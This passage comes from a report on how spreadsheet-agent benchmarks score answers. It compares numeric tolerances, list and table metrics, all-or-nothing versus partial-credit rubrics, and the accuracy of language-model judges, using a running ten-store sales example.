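| "1000" | Pass | Pass | Pass, if a bare number means thousands | Pass, if a bare number means thousands |
| "about 1,020" | Fail | Pass (2% off) | Fail | Pass, if a bare number means thousands |

The rule that compares only the numbers and allows a 5% difference is close to the program stages of FinSheet-Bench. There, "$1.0 million" would probably go on to a language model, which could accept it as correct. The rule that converts units and requires an exact match is close to OfficeQA Pro's, and the last column combines unit conversion with SleuthBench's tolerance.

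The only wrong total in the table, 1,020, comes from counting store J twice, and both 5% rules accept it. The programs ignore the word "about", which would suggest to a person that the figure is rough.

Rounding can also hide the same mistake. An agent that counts store J twice gets $1,020,000, which it may also report as "$1.0 million". That reply passes the exact rule because rounding removed the wrong digits.

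### What the tolerance does to scores and rankings

*EvoSkill* (Alzubi, Provenzano and colleagues, 2026) scored one agent's answers to the OfficeQA questions at five tolerances. The agent ran Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model. The middle column shows which answers each tolerance would accept for the ten-store total.

| Tolerance | Totals accepted if the reference is 1,000 | Agent's score on OfficeQA |
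|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 60.6% |
| 0.1% | 999 to 1,001 | 66.3% |
| 1% | 990 to 1,010 | 72.8% |
| 5% | 950 to 1,050 | 77.2% |
| 10% | 900 to 1,100 | 79.7% |

Most of the increase comes within the first 1%. Some of those near misses will come from correct methods with slightly different rounding, and others will be errors, such as a figure from the wrong bulletin. The size of the difference doesn't distinguish the two.

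A wider tolerance can also erase a difference between systems. Alzubi and colleagues compared several versions of their agent with different sets of learned instructions. At zero tolerance, the version that combined instructions from several training runs scored 68.1%, 2.3 points ahead of the next best at 65.8%. At 5% tolerance, both scored 80.5%. Each version ran only once, so the 2.3-point gap may be partly chance.

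Widening the tolerance beyond 5% seems to matter less. In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) scored six models on 670 calculation problems with tolerances of 5%, 10% and 20%. Going from 5% to 20% raised each score by 1.9 to 3.4 points and did not change the models' ranking. Most of the wrong answers were off by much more than 20%.

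Results reported under the same benchmark name may use different tolerances. EvalScope, a toolkit for running benchmarks, scores the 133 OfficeQA questions with a tolerance of 1%, although the benchmark's own main results use zero. In the table above, raising the tolerance from zero to 1% raises the score on the full set of questions by 12 points.

Other researchers use several tolerances at once. *SkillSmith* (2026) is a system that improves an agent's instructions and tools. While improving the agent, it gives partial credit, from 1.0 for an exact answer down to 0.2 for one that is off by between 5% and 10%. An answer of 1,020 for the ten-store total would score 0.4. The paper reports final accuracy at zero tolerance, which makes the results easier to compare.

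### A change of ranks from exact to 1%

Pall's study of the financial regulation questions also found that the rounding limit can change a model's rank. In this part of the study, a small language model, Microsoft's phi4-mini, scored most of the replies, with instructions to accept rounding within 1%. Pall ran it twice more on the same replies, once with a limit of 0.1% and once without the rounding clause. DeepSeek-R1-Distill ranked second under exact matching, fourth at 0.1% and seventh at 1%.

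| Judge's rounding rule | DeepSeek-R1-Distill's correct answers, out of 406 | Rank | Models with a higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 388 (95.6%) | 2, tied with four others | 1 |
| Within 0.1% | 384 (94.6%) | 4 | 5 |
| Within 1% | 375 (92.4%) | 7, tied with one other | 6 |

The drop looks large partly because the scores were so close. Under exact matching, five models tied for second place. With a 1% tolerance, the first-placed model had only 10 more correct answers than DeepSeek-R1-Distill.

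The study is also weak evidence about tolerance itself. When a program applies a wider tolerance to the same replies, every answer that passed before still passes, so no score can fall. Yet 11 of the 12 models scored lower at 1% than under exact matching, so some of the judge's verdicts must have changed for reasons other than the size of the error. Only 92 of the 406 questions are about numerical reasoning, so many of the changed verdicts may not have involved rounding at all. Pall's test does show that a small change to a model judge's instructions can reorder a close leaderboard. A benchmark that uses a numeric tolerance should have a program apply it wherever the program can extract the number.

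### Allowing a tolerance or stating the rounding

A tolerance is justified when careful people using a sound method would still get slightly different numbers. This applies to SleuthBench's fitted peaks, readings taken from a chart, and some forecasts and statistical estimates in workbooks where the question leaves the method open. The tolerance should be about as large as the differences between the results of good methods. SpatialBench sets its tolerances this way for each question.

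A total, count or lookup has one correct value, though it can be written in different ways. Everyone who adds up the right ten stores, for example, gets 1,000. For these questions, it is better to state the unit and rounding in the question and require an exact match when scoring. One OfficeQA Pro question asks for the slope and intercept of a fitted line, both rounded to the nearest thousandth. It also specifies the fitting method and the years to use, so the calculation has one correct answer.

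But colleagues rarely write such detailed questions, so adding these details to the requests in GDP.xlsx would make the test less realistic. If requests are loosely worded, a scorer can instead accept any correctly rounded answer with a minimum precision, such as three significant figures. "$1.00 million" would then pass, while an agent that counted store J twice would round its total to "$1.02 million" and fail.

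A benchmark can apply tolerances to some questions and not others. LongDS-Bench applies one only where the reference answer includes it. Setting a tolerance for each question is extra work for a benchmark's makers, but it is manageable for 70 expert tasks, and a benchmark with 16 templates needs at most 16 decisions.

Any tolerance should also be smaller than the smallest mistake the question should catch. Counting store J twice adds 2% to the ten-store total, so the tolerance there should be less than 2%. If the question asked for total sales in thousands of dollars, to the nearest thousand, no tolerance would be necessary.

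## When does an answer with several parts count as correct?

A correct answer to the ten-store question has two parts, a total of 1,000 and a list of stores H, I and J. If an agent gets the total right but leaves out store I, it could earn no credit, partial credit or full credit, depending on the scoring rule.

Many spreadsheet questions call for an answer with several parts, such as a list, a table, a set of name-value pairs (the number of companies in each fund, for example), or a chain of replies in which each builds on the one before.

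### Measuring how close a list is

Most list scoring starts from precision, the share of the items in the answer that are correct, and recall, the share of the correct items that appear in the answer. If an agent answers "H, J", its precision is 1 because both stores are correct, and its recall is 2/3 because it found two of the three correct stores.

Two common formulas combine missing and extra items in one number. The F1 score is

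F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

which gives 0.80 for "H, J". Jaccard similarity is the number of items in both lists divided by the number in either list. Two stores are in both lists and three are in at least one, so it is 2/3, or 0.67.

| Reply | Precision | Recall | F1 | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H, J | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| G, H, I, J | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
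| G, H, I | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| All ten stores | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| H, I, J, J | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

F1 and Jaccard always rank two replies to the same question in the same order, but F1 is higher unless both scores are 0 or both are 1. A pass mark of 0.75 is therefore stricter with Jaccard. The reply "H, J" would pass on F1 and fail on Jaccard.

The last row gets a perfect score because these measures treat each list as a set, in which repeats don't count. An agent that mistook the duplicate row for a fourth small store would lose no points, but it would give the wrong answer if asked how many stores sold 60 or less.

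Scoring also requires a rule for when two items match. If the rule is exact text comparison, "Store H" doesn't match "H", and the mismatch counts twice, as a missing item and as an extra one. A looser rule can accept wrong items. *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (Ma, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) allows small differences in some names, such as an investment fund with or without its ticker code, and the allowance averages 20% of the name's length. An allowance that size would accept "Fund III" for "Fund II", because the two differ by one character.

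### How many items a list can miss in FinSheet-Bench

The scorer that Ravnik and colleagues wrote for FinSheet-Bench compares lists by Jaccard similarity. Its first program stage uses a similarity threshold of 0.95 to accept a list, and its second uses 0.75.

Suppose the newest fund has 20 companies and a reply leaves out four of them. The similarity is 16/20, or 0.80, which is too low for the first stage but high enough for the second, so the incomplete list counts as correct. A reply that lists all 20 companies plus six from another fund would also pass, with a similarity of 20/26, or 0.77. Even the first stage, which the team calls exact matching, accepts a 20-item list with one company missing.

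The rule allows more errors on longer lists, where an agent also has more rows to overlook. On the ten-store list, leaving out one store gives 0.67 and fails, while adding one gives exactly 0.75 and passes. On a list of all 152 companies in the largest FinSheet-Bench file, an answer could leave out 38 and still pass.

Name-value pairs have the same two thresholds. When the question is how many companies each fund has, the program checks each fund's number separately and passes the reply if at least 95% of the pairs are right, or at least 75% at the second stage. With eight funds, a reply with two wrong counts can pass at the second stage.

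The rules also ignore order, although one of the 16 templates asks for companies sorted by their earnings when the fund bought them. A program that compares sets would pass the right companies in any order. Yet the ten model configurations averaged only 37.5% on this template, against 85.5% when they had to list the companies in the newest fund. Part of the reason may be that programs decided only about 23% of list answers, while language models judged 73% and could fail a list for being in the wrong order. If so, the same badly sorted list could pass when a program can parse it and fail when extra commentary means a model has to judge it.

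Scoring order properly isn't difficult: a program can require the exact sequence, or give partial credit for the share of item pairs in the right order. From lowest to highest sales, the three small stores are J, I, H. The reply "J, H, I" has two of its three pairs in the right order, so it would score 0.67.

### Rules that check for only one kind of mistake

Some of the 104 database questions that Ma, Shankar and colleagues wrote have lists as answers. Their programs pass a reply if it contains every correct item, whatever else it contains. The team accepts this because finding wrong additions would take a person or a model judge, which would make scoring harder to scale and less repeatable. But an agent could pass the ten-store list question by naming all ten stores, without filtering them. If the agent had to put its list in a fixed format, as some benchmarks in the previous section require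 for numbers, a program could count the extra items too.

Two other benchmarks, *SPM-Bench* (2026) for microscopy and *FinMTM* (2026) for finance, give a score of zero for any wrong choice on multiple-choice questions with several correct options. If no choice is wrong, the score is the share of correct options chosen.

| Reply | Jaccard of at least 0.75 | Every correct item appears | Share found, zero for any wrong item | Same set as the reference |
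|---|---|---|---|---|
| H, J | Fail | Fail | 0.67 | Fail |
| G, H, I, J | Pass, just | Pass | 0 | Fail |
| All ten stores | Fail | Pass | 0 | Fail |
| H, I, J, J | Pass | Pass | 1 | Pass |

Whether it does more harm to forgive missing items or wrong ones depends on which mistake agents make more often. *INS-ActBench* (2026), a test of actuarial skills, includes case questions with several correct options and normally requires exactly the right set. Giving half credit to replies that chose only some of the correct options clearly raised every model's score, and the paper concludes that models miss correct options more often than they choose wrong ones. Those questions list the options, whereas an agent in a workbook has to find the candidates itself, so omissions are probably at least as common there. If so, a rule that forgives omissions would forgive the more frequent mistake.

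### When the answer is a table

Some questions ask for a table with several facts about each entry. *WideSearch* (2025), in which agents gather such tables from the web, reports precision, recall and F1 for both whole rows and single items, and the share of tables that are entirely correct. *Ko-WideSearch* (Jeong, 2026) uses similar measures for 228 Korean tables. Its Item-F1 checks only whether the reply has the right rows, identified by a key such as a name. Column-F1 checks the individual facts in those rows, and Row-F1 counts a row only if its key and all its facts are correct.

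Suppose the ten-store question asked for the small stores and their sales, and an agent replied "H 60, I 40, J 40" because it had added the two J rows together. The answer's Item-F1 would be 1, since it named the right stores, but its Row-F1 would be 0.67, and the table as a whole would fail. A scorer that checked only the names would miss the double-counting.

Item-F1 can be much higher than Row-F1. In one of Jeong's results, Item-F1 was 92.8 and Row-F1 was 53.7 because the agent found nearly all the items but got at least one fact wrong in many rows. A spreadsheet benchmark that reported only Item-F1 would overstate how well such an agent performs.

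### Completeness and exclusivity criteria

GDP.xlsx uses rubrics to check answers that contain lists. Garre and colleagues sort their 791 criteria into five main forms, with one left over that covers only optional content. The examples in the table are for the ten-store sheet.

| Form | Criteria | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | 357 | A stated fact or value | Gives the total as 1,000 |
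| Completeness | 97 | Every item of a set | Names H, I and J |
| Exclusivity | 72 | No item outside the set | Names no other store |
| Conditional | 124 | Correct details for the items the reply includes | If it names store H, gives its sales as 60 |
| Prohibition | 140 | Avoiding a particular error | Does not add the subtotals to the store sales |

A completeness criterion requires a recall of 1, and an exclusivity criterion requires a precision of 1. In 39 of the 70 tasks the rubric has both, so the agent must give exactly the right set. An answer with one item missing fails whether the full list has three items or 20.

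The separate criteria also make failures easier to interpret than a single similarity score. The answer "H, J" fails completeness, and "G, H, I, J" fails exclusivity. A reply that names the right stores but gives the wrong sales for H fails only the conditional criterion.

However, an empty reply would meet 263 of the 791 criteria, or 33%. A conditional criterion counts as met if its condition never arises, so a reply that doesn't mention store H can't fail for getting its sales wrong. An empty reply also avoids nearly every forbidden error.

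In GDP.xlsx, Garre and colleagues rank agents by the share of attempts that meet every criterion, not by the average share of criteria met. Under average credit, an empty reply would score about a third of the marks, and the benchmark grades any attempt that reaches the 200-turn limit as an empty reply. An agent could also score higher by leaving out a difficult item, since any conditional criteria about that item would then count as met. Each rubric has at least one affirmative or completeness criterion, so an empty reply can't pass.

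### How small errors add up

Under all-or-nothing scoring, an answer passes only if every part of it is correct. If an agent gets each part right with probability p, and the parts are independent, it gets all n parts right with probability pⁿ. With eleven parts at 95% each, which is about the average number of criteria in a GDP.xlsx rubric, that gives

0.95¹¹ ≈ 0.57

so the agent would pass 57% of the time. The GDP.xlsx rubrics have between 3 and 30 criteria. At the same 95%, the agent would pass 86% of tasks with three parts and 21% of those with 30. To pass 90% of tasks with eleven parts, it would have to get each part right about 99% of the time.

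The parts are rarely independent, though. An agent that never opens the right sheet may fail five criteria at once, while one that understands the workbook may meet them all. When errors cluster like this, more answers pass than the formula predicts for the same average accuracy per part.

### Linked questions in DataGovBench

Scores on DataGovBench depend on which rule is used. Its question sets often contain several linked questions, and Hasegawa and colleagues report two accuracies for them. Whole accuracy is the share of the 211 sets in which every question is answered correctly. Individual accuracy is the share of all 414 questions answered correctly.

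| Model, run with the team's agent | Whole sets correct | Individual questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.3% | 50.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38.9% | 53.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 34.8% | 48.9% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash solved more sets than Claude Sonnet 4.6 (83 to 82), but Claude answered more of the 414 questions correctly (221 to 208). The one-set lead is too small to mean anything, and the 13-question lead is also modest.

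Gemini's 39.3% is higher than the roughly one-third we would expect if all the questions were independent and equally hard. Either its mistakes tend to fall in the same sets, or the single questions are easier than the linked ones.

One cause of clustering is that a later question may depend on an earlier answer. For example, an agent might be asked which stores in the ten-store sheet sold 60 or less, what those stores sold in total, and what share of all sales that was. The correct answers are H, I and J; 120; and 12%. An agent that overlooks the hidden row for store I will answer H and J; 80; and 8%. That one mistake makes all three answers wrong, even though the agent's addition and division are correct.

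Hasegawa and colleagues found that in 8.7% of Gemini's errors, the model relied on a flawed answer from an earlier turn and its later reasoning was mostly correct. So individual accuracy isn't always the more lenient measure, because it counts the missed row three times, while whole accuracy counts it once.

A benchmark could avoid the repeated penalty by supplying the correct earlier answers before each new question, which tests each step separately. It could also accept a later answer that follows correctly from an earlier wrong one, as many examiners do. Either method would show more clearly which steps an agent can do, but not how often it gets the right answer at the end of the chain, which matters more to someone using the agent.

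### Target cells and whole workbooks in SpreadsheetBench 2

Editing benchmarks have many more parts to score. *SpreadsheetBench 2* has 100 financial modelling tasks, 100 debugging tasks, 97 template-completion tasks and 24 chart tasks. Experts made them from finished workbooks, for instance by removing a section for the agent to fill in.

For every type except charts, it reports two measures. The program compares the input workbook with the reference to find the target cells, which are the ones the agent has to change. Modification is the average share of target cells with the right value. Accuracy is the share of tasks in which every cell in the finished workbook matches the reference, including the cells the agent should have left alone. If an agent fills in all the target cells correctly but wrongly changes one other cell, the task gets full marks for modification but doesn't count as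 correct for accuracy.

| Task type | Average cells to change | Claude Opus 4.6, target cells correct | Claude Opus 4.6, tasks fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 66 | 92.0% | 52.6% |
| Financial modelling | 1,165 | 89.7% | 34.0% |
| Debugging | 657 | 50.4% | 12.0% |

The errors in these results are also clustered. If cells failed independently at a rate of about 10%, almost no financial model with hundreds of target cells would be entirely correct, yet 34 of 100 were. In the 66 that failed, an average of about 84% of the target cells were still correct.

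A workbook that is mostly right can still be misleading. One debugging task uses a 13-sheet model of a company takeover that contains three double-counting errors. Claude Opus 4.6 found all three and fixed two, but it left the third, in which two balance-sheet lines drew on the same source cells. It got 89.7% of the target cells right and failed the task. The remaining error makes one cell 15% too high, at 1,259.34 instead of 1,094.14.

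Chart tasks are exempt from the all-or-nothing rule. They are scored by the average share of rubric criteria met, and this score counts towards the benchmark's overall accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6's overall 34.9% therefore combines both kinds of scoring. Without the charts it would be 32.7%.

In the original SpreadsheetBench, Ma and colleagues ran each solution on several versions of a spreadsheet and scored it with two rules borrowed from programming contests. The soft score gives credit for each version the solution handles, and the hard score requires all of them. *SheetCompass* (2026), a method for spreadsheet agents, still reports both. Suppose a solution for the ten-store sheet removes the subtotals but not the duplicate. If only one of three versions of the sheet is free of duplicates, the solution would get a soft score of 0.33 and a hard score of 0. The soft score shows that the solution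 sometimes works, but a user who doesn't know whether a sheet has duplicates couldn't rely on it.

### Partial credit or full marks only

The best argument for partial credit is that it gets more information from a small set of tasks. On the debugging tasks in *SpreadsheetBench 2*, DeepSeek-V3.2 fully repaired 10 of the 100 workbooks and GPT-5.2 fully repaired 8, but GPT-5.2 corrected 39% of the target cells and DeepSeek-V3.2 corrected 29%. A difference of two workbooks could easily be chance, so the cell scores are probably stronger evidence of which model is better at repairs.

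*Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking work with 25 tasks in each of its two settings, found something similar. It reports both average credit and the rate of full passes. In one setting, the top model's lead over two rivals was larger than chance would likely explain on average credit, but on full passes this was true of its lead over only one of them.

Partial credit also requires a weight for each part, and a simple average often weights the parts badly. The ten-store rubric earlier in this report has one criterion for the total and two for the list. An agent that names the right stores but adds up the whole column and reports sales of 2,020 meets two of the three criteria. It would score 67% even though its total is more than double the company's actual sales.

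Some benchmarks deal with this by treating certain criteria as critical. In *Bank-World*, failing a mandatory requirement sets the score to zero, and in its single-turn tasks the main decision and the required actions carry 50–60% of the marks. *PPT-Eval* (2026), which tests agents on PowerPoint tasks, considered giving no credit unless every critical criterion passes, but found that this often left real progress without credit. It instead uses a formula that gives proportional credit while still putting weight on the critical parts. It also requires that an agent that makes no progress score zero, a condition that average credit on the GDP.xlsx rubrics would not meet.

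The argument for giving credit only to fully correct answers is based on how people use them. Someone who receives a list of tenancies with one missing doesn't know that it is incomplete. If they have to recheck the whole workbook to find out, the agent has saved them little work, even if its answer is 90% right. This argument is strongest when the parts belong together, like the items of a list or the cells of a financial model, and weaker when each part is useful by itself. For example, the total in the ten-store answer is still correct and useful if the list is missing store I.

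If a benchmark is meant to show whether someone could hand over a task, its main score should therefore be the share of answers that are completely correct. It should also report partial scores, which help developers find out what went wrong and help readers compare agents that rarely pass. For lists, it should report precision and recall separately, since one combined number doesn't show whether the agent missed items or added wrong ones. A pass threshold such as 0.75 hides the errors in lists that pass and gives no credit to those that fall just short.

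All-or-nothing scoring also compounds the scorer's mistakes. If a scorer has an independent 1% chance of wrongly rejecting each criterion that a reply meets, a perfect reply to a task with eleven criteria fails about 10% of the time.

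## How reliable are language models as graders?

A scoring program can miss a correct answer if the wording differs from what it looks for. Suppose an agent answers the ten-store question with "Sales came to a million dollars, and only the last three stores in the South sold 60 or less." That is correct, but a program that looks for the number 1,000 and the letters H, I and J would mark it wrong. Many benchmarks send such replies to a model judge, a language model that compares the reply with the reference answer or a rubric and decides whether it passes.

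Model judges can pass wrong answers and fail correct ones, and they may grade the same reply differently a second time.

### Two judges in FinSheet-Bench

In FinSheet-Bench, about 48% of answers went to a model judge because the two program stages couldn't score them. The judge receives the reference answer and the reply, and returns a yes-or-no verdict, a confidence score, the value it found in the reply, and an explanation. Unlike the program stages, it can recognise that "four" means 4.

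Ravnik and colleagues had two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, judge all 2,332 of these answers. The judges agreed on 2,171 (93.1%), and people reviewed the other 161.

The 93.1% measures how often the judges agreed, not how often they were right. When two judges disagree on a yes-or-no verdict, exactly one is wrong and a person can find out which, but nobody rechecks an answer that both judges graded incorrectly, because their verdicts match.

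The number of these hidden errors depends on whether the same replies mislead both judges. If the judges made mistakes independently, a 6.9% disagreement rate would mean that each was wrong about 3.6% of the time and that both were wrong on only about three of the 2,332 answers. But judges often make the same mistakes. *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a benchmark of riddles from many cultures, found that its two judges shared about two-thirds of their errors. If the judges in FinSheet-Bench shared errors at the same rate, both would be wrong on about 161 answers, or 3% of everything the benchmark scored. The real number is probably lower, because riddles leave more room for interpretation than fund names and amounts, but the agreement rate isn't enough to work out how much lower.

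### Comparing judges with people

To find out how accurate a judge is, people have to grade the same replies. The simple share of matching verdicts can be misleading. If 90% of the replies are wrong, a judge that fails everything will match a careful person 90% of the time. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

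A kappa of 0 means the graders agree no more often than chance would produce, and 1 means they always agree.

*ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of factual questions with lists as answers, compared its language model judge with human graders on 3,313 list items. They agreed on 92.8% of the items, while chance alone would have produced about 65% agreement, which gives a kappa of 0.793. The judge's F1 scores were very close to the human ones, and slightly lower on average.

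That is good enough for average scores, where errors in opposite directions partly cancel. It is less reassuring for all-or-nothing scoring, where one disputed item could change the verdict on a whole list. The lists averaged about 5.8 items, so if the judge and the human graders disagree on 7.2% of items, and the disagreements are independent, about 35% of lists would contain at least one disputed item.

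*CulturalRiddles* found a similar kappa of 0.79 to 0.81 between each judge and each of two human graders, close to the agreement between the two people. However, the judges were particularly lenient with some of the strongest models tested. Both judges accepted 9.0% of the answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro that people had rejected, and 6.9% of those from GPT-5.5. A leaderboard scored this way would exaggerate the leaders' advantage. The judges also rejected 25 to 29% of valid answers that differed from the reference, compared with about 5% of answers that people labelled simply correct.

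The test closest to this report's subject is in *Q&A on Any Spreadsheet Requires Interpreting Its Grid Structure* (2026). In one experiment, a panel of five language-model judges scored answers about spreadsheets from 1 to 5. The panel was within one point of a human grader on at least 96% of questions, and its scores averaged about 0.1 points lower. But on this scale, a 4 means the answer gets the core question right with less detail, while a 3 means it addresses a different aspect of the question or gives only loosely related information. The 96% can therefore include wrong answers that the human scored 3 and the panel scored 4.

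*MBABench* (Yen, Poeltl and colleagues, 2026) tested a judge that grades finance workbooks built by agents. The judge matched 92% of 408 expert annotations. Its balanced accuracy, which weights passes and fails equally, was 88%, so it was less accurate on the rarer verdict.

They also planted 54 errors in seven reference workbooks to test the judge. It caught 50, including all 11 that affected the accuracy of the results. The four it missed included both errors in absolute references, the dollar signs that keep a formula pointing at the same cell when someone copies it.

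A judge that sees the formulas can catch mistakes that a comparison of results can't. In one MBABench task, an agent added up a window of quarters that was off by one. The quarterly figures were so similar that its answer still matched the expected value, but the judge found the error. The agent would have passed a question-answering task that checked only the answer.

### Numbers and units

Model judges have particular trouble with numbers. Goldie, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Data Generation & Multi-Step RL for Reasoning & Tool Use*, reviewed 100 verdicts from each of three judges on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems.

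| Judge | False pass rate | False fail rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27b | 15% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 10% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4% | 0% |

All the errors involved units. Gemma scored answers too high and GPT-4o scored them too low, so the same answers could get quite different scores depending on the judge. On text questions, Gemma's error rates were 4% and 1%. The three judges tended to rank models in the same order, though, so comparisons between models were more reliable than individual scores.

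These judges are now far out of date, and newer ones do much better on simple numbers. *KCSAT-ML* (2026), a benchmark of exam questions, used GPT-5 as its judge and compared it with fixed rules on 70,431 attempts at questions with whole-number answers. The verdicts matched 99.31% of the time. In the 483 mismatches, the judge passed 351 answers that the rules failed and failed 132 that the rules passed. The paper reports no systematic tendency in either direction. The judge was lenient more often than strict, but the difference is only about 0.3% of all verdicts.

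However, this test covers only the answers that were easy to check. The rules couldn't extract a final answer from 26% of the attempts, and those are the ones that need a judge. The test's answers were also whole numbers, which avoid most of the trouble with thousands, percentages and rounding in spreadsheets. A judge, like a program, can't reliably match "$1.0 million" to "1,000" unless the reference answer includes its unit.

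Judges are weaker at grading the reasoning that leads to a number. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) compared model judges' marks with experts' marks on people's solutions to maths problems. The judges tended to give too many points when a solution looked plausible or reached the right result. In two examples, the judge named the student's key mistake and still scored the solution too highly. The paper concludes that the main problem was applying the marking scheme rather than noticing errors. This is a reason to ask judges for separate yes-or-no verdicts, as a rubric does, because an overall score lets them give too much credit despite an error they have found.

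### Wrong workbooks that judges pass

A judge's reliability also depends on its rubric. *RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of writing rubrics for the workbook-editing tasks in SpreadsheetBench 2. Three models (GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5) each attempted 259 of its tasks, excluding the charts, producing 777 workbooks.

The benchmark's own cell-comparison program determined which cells were correct. The researchers counted a workbook as wrong if fewer than 80% of the cells the agent had to change were correct, and 312 workbooks were wrong. A judge based on GPT-5.6 Sol then graded every workbook from 0 to 4 with each rubric, and a grade of at least 3.5 was a pass.

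A model wrote the simpler rubrics from only the task and the input workbook, without guidance on how to write a rubric. The RubricCraft system also receives detailed instructions and the differences between the input and reference workbooks. It then tests its rubric on an attempted solution, fixes unfair or unclear criteria, and adds missing ones.

| Measure | Rubric from the task alone | RubricCraft rubric |
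|---|---|---|
| Wrong workbooks that passed (of 312) | 42.6% | 29.5% |
| Workbooks accepted by the benchmark's program that failed (of 190) | 2.6% | 0% |
| Workbooks with at least 95% of target cells right that failed (of 331) | 6.6% | 2.4% |
| Verdicts that changed when the judge graded the same workbook three times (of 242, all by GPT-6 Astra) | 7.4% | 9.1% |

The RubricCraft rubrics were clearly better, but a judge using them still passed about three in ten wrong workbooks. The simpler rubrics were nearly five times as long, so length didn't make the grading stricter. They also contradicted about 14% of the benchmark's expected values, compared with 2.6% for the RubricCraft rubrics.

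Hasanbeig and colleagues credit the improvement to the instructions and to letting the rubric writer see the reference changes. The experiment doesn't separate the two, but it makes sense that a writer who knows the answer writes a better rubric. Trying the rubrics on solutions and repairing them made little difference. When the judge regraded GPT-6 Astra's workbooks, it passed 32.7% of the wrong ones with RubricCraft's first drafts and 32.1% with the repaired rubrics.

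Raising the pass mark to a perfect 4 didn't solve the problem either. The RubricCraft rubrics then passed 9.0% of the wrong workbooks, but they also rejected more than a third of the workbooks with at least 95% of the target cells right.

Whether the judge could see calculated values mattered about as much as the rubric. The agents had saved their workbooks with formulas but no calculated results. With these files, the judge passed 43 to 52% of GPT-6 Astra's wrong workbooks under the RubricCraft rubrics, and 16.5% of its verdicts changed between gradings. After the researchers recalculated the files in Excel, the figures fell to about 32% and 9%. In one bond model, an agent had treated the whole final payment of $15,900 as interest, so the workbook showed a gain of $15,825 instead of $825. The judge gave the workbook full marks after reading the formulas, but when it could see the values,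 it gave 2.7 out of 4 and named the errors.

These rates shouldn't be applied directly to text answers, because the median task has 142 target cells, whereas a reply to a question may contain only a number and a short list. Some reference workbooks were also faulty, so a few answers counted as false passes were correct.

### How the GDP.xlsx judge works

The judge in GDP.xlsx starts with better guidance than the judges above, because it applies rubrics that professionals wrote, and the criteria about values include the expected value.

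When the agent finishes, the judge starts in the same container, the isolated computer where the agent worked. The judge is also an agent, built on the open-source coding agent OpenCode. In a single session, it receives the request, the input file's name, and every criterion in the rubric, and it reads the agent's reply. It may then open the workbook and run code to check the reply's claims.

The judge may not complete the task itself or give credit for anything the reply doesn't contain. Suppose an agent answers the ten-store question with "1,000; H and J". The judge can open the sheet, find the hidden row, and see that store I sold 40, but it must still fail the criterion that requires all three stores, because the reply doesn't name store I.

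For each criterion, the judge writes its reasoning before giving a yes-or-no verdict. If the verdict is a fail, it must also identify the part of the reply with the problem. The instructions cover how to handle criteria with several parts, equivalent wording, extra content, and conditions that never arise. The same model and instructions grade every attempt by every agent.

Garre and colleagues don't name the judge model or report any comparison between its verdicts and those of human graders. The design is sensible, but readers can't tell how often the judge is wrong. Using one judge for every agent makes the grading consistent, but that judge can still score some models more leniently than others, as in *CulturalRiddles*. Hasanbeig and colleagues also cite earlier research showing that judges prefer text they generated themselves. Because the judge is unnamed, readers can't check whether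 it comes from the same developer as one of the leading agents.

Rubrics protect against some of the judge's errors, because a wrong reply passes only if the judge overlooks every criterion the reply fails. If a judge has a 15% chance of overlooking each failed criterion, independently of the others, a reply that fails one criterion has a 15% chance of passing, and a reply that fails three has about a 0.3% chance. Nearly correct replies, such as a list with one tenancy missing, are therefore the most likely to pass wrongly.

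### Ways to reduce judge errors

The simplest remedy is to score answers by program whenever possible. In BLUEFIN, Kundurthy and colleagues use a language model to judge the workbooks that agents build and edit, and its scores agree well with the experts' consensus (0.826 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). But they score the benchmark's 39 question-answering tasks by program. In their sample task, the agent must return a value, a unit and a source cell in fixed fields. The program checks that the value is within 0.05 of 113.00 and that the answer depends on the source cell.

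Using a program to screen answers for a language-model judge helps only if the program's rules are strict. FinSheet-Bench's second stage accepts lists that are a quarter wrong and numbers almost 5% off, and a wrong answer that passes there never reaches a judge. It would be safer for the program to accept only exact matches and send everything else, including near misses, to a judge, though the judge would have more work.

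A majority vote among several judges removes errors that only one of them makes. If three judges are each wrong 5% of the time, independently, the vote is wrong only 0.7% of the time. But if all three misread the same unit, the vote doesn't help. Judges from different developers may share fewer errors, although the overlap between the two in *CulturalRiddles* was still large. Disagreement between judges is probably more useful than the vote, because it helps identify answers worth sending to a person. In *CulturalRiddles*, people also disagreed more often about the answers on which the judges disagreed.

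Of the remedies here, only checking a sample of verdicts by hand measures a judge's errors against people's verdicts, but a small sample can easily miss rare errors. If a person checks 100 verdicts and finds no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, which is too high for all-or-nothing scoring with long rubrics.

GDP.xlsx produced up to 79,100 verdicts (791 criteria, five attempts and 20 agents), too many to check by hand, but a few hundred well-chosen checks would still be very useful. The leading agent passed about 134 of its 350 attempts, few enough for one person to review for false passes. The best place to look for false fails would be the attempts that failed only one criterion. Human graders also make mistakes, especially when they check a long list of criteria against a large workbook, so at least two people should grade the disputed cases.

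A judge can also open the file and recompute the answer. The GDP.xlsx judge can do this to check a claim, and *FrontierFinance* (2026), a benchmark of financial modelling, gives its judge a tool for reading and analysing Excel files. Recomputing can catch a false statement that the rubric doesn't cover. But it is a poor substitute for a reference answer, because the judge then has to solve the task it is grading.

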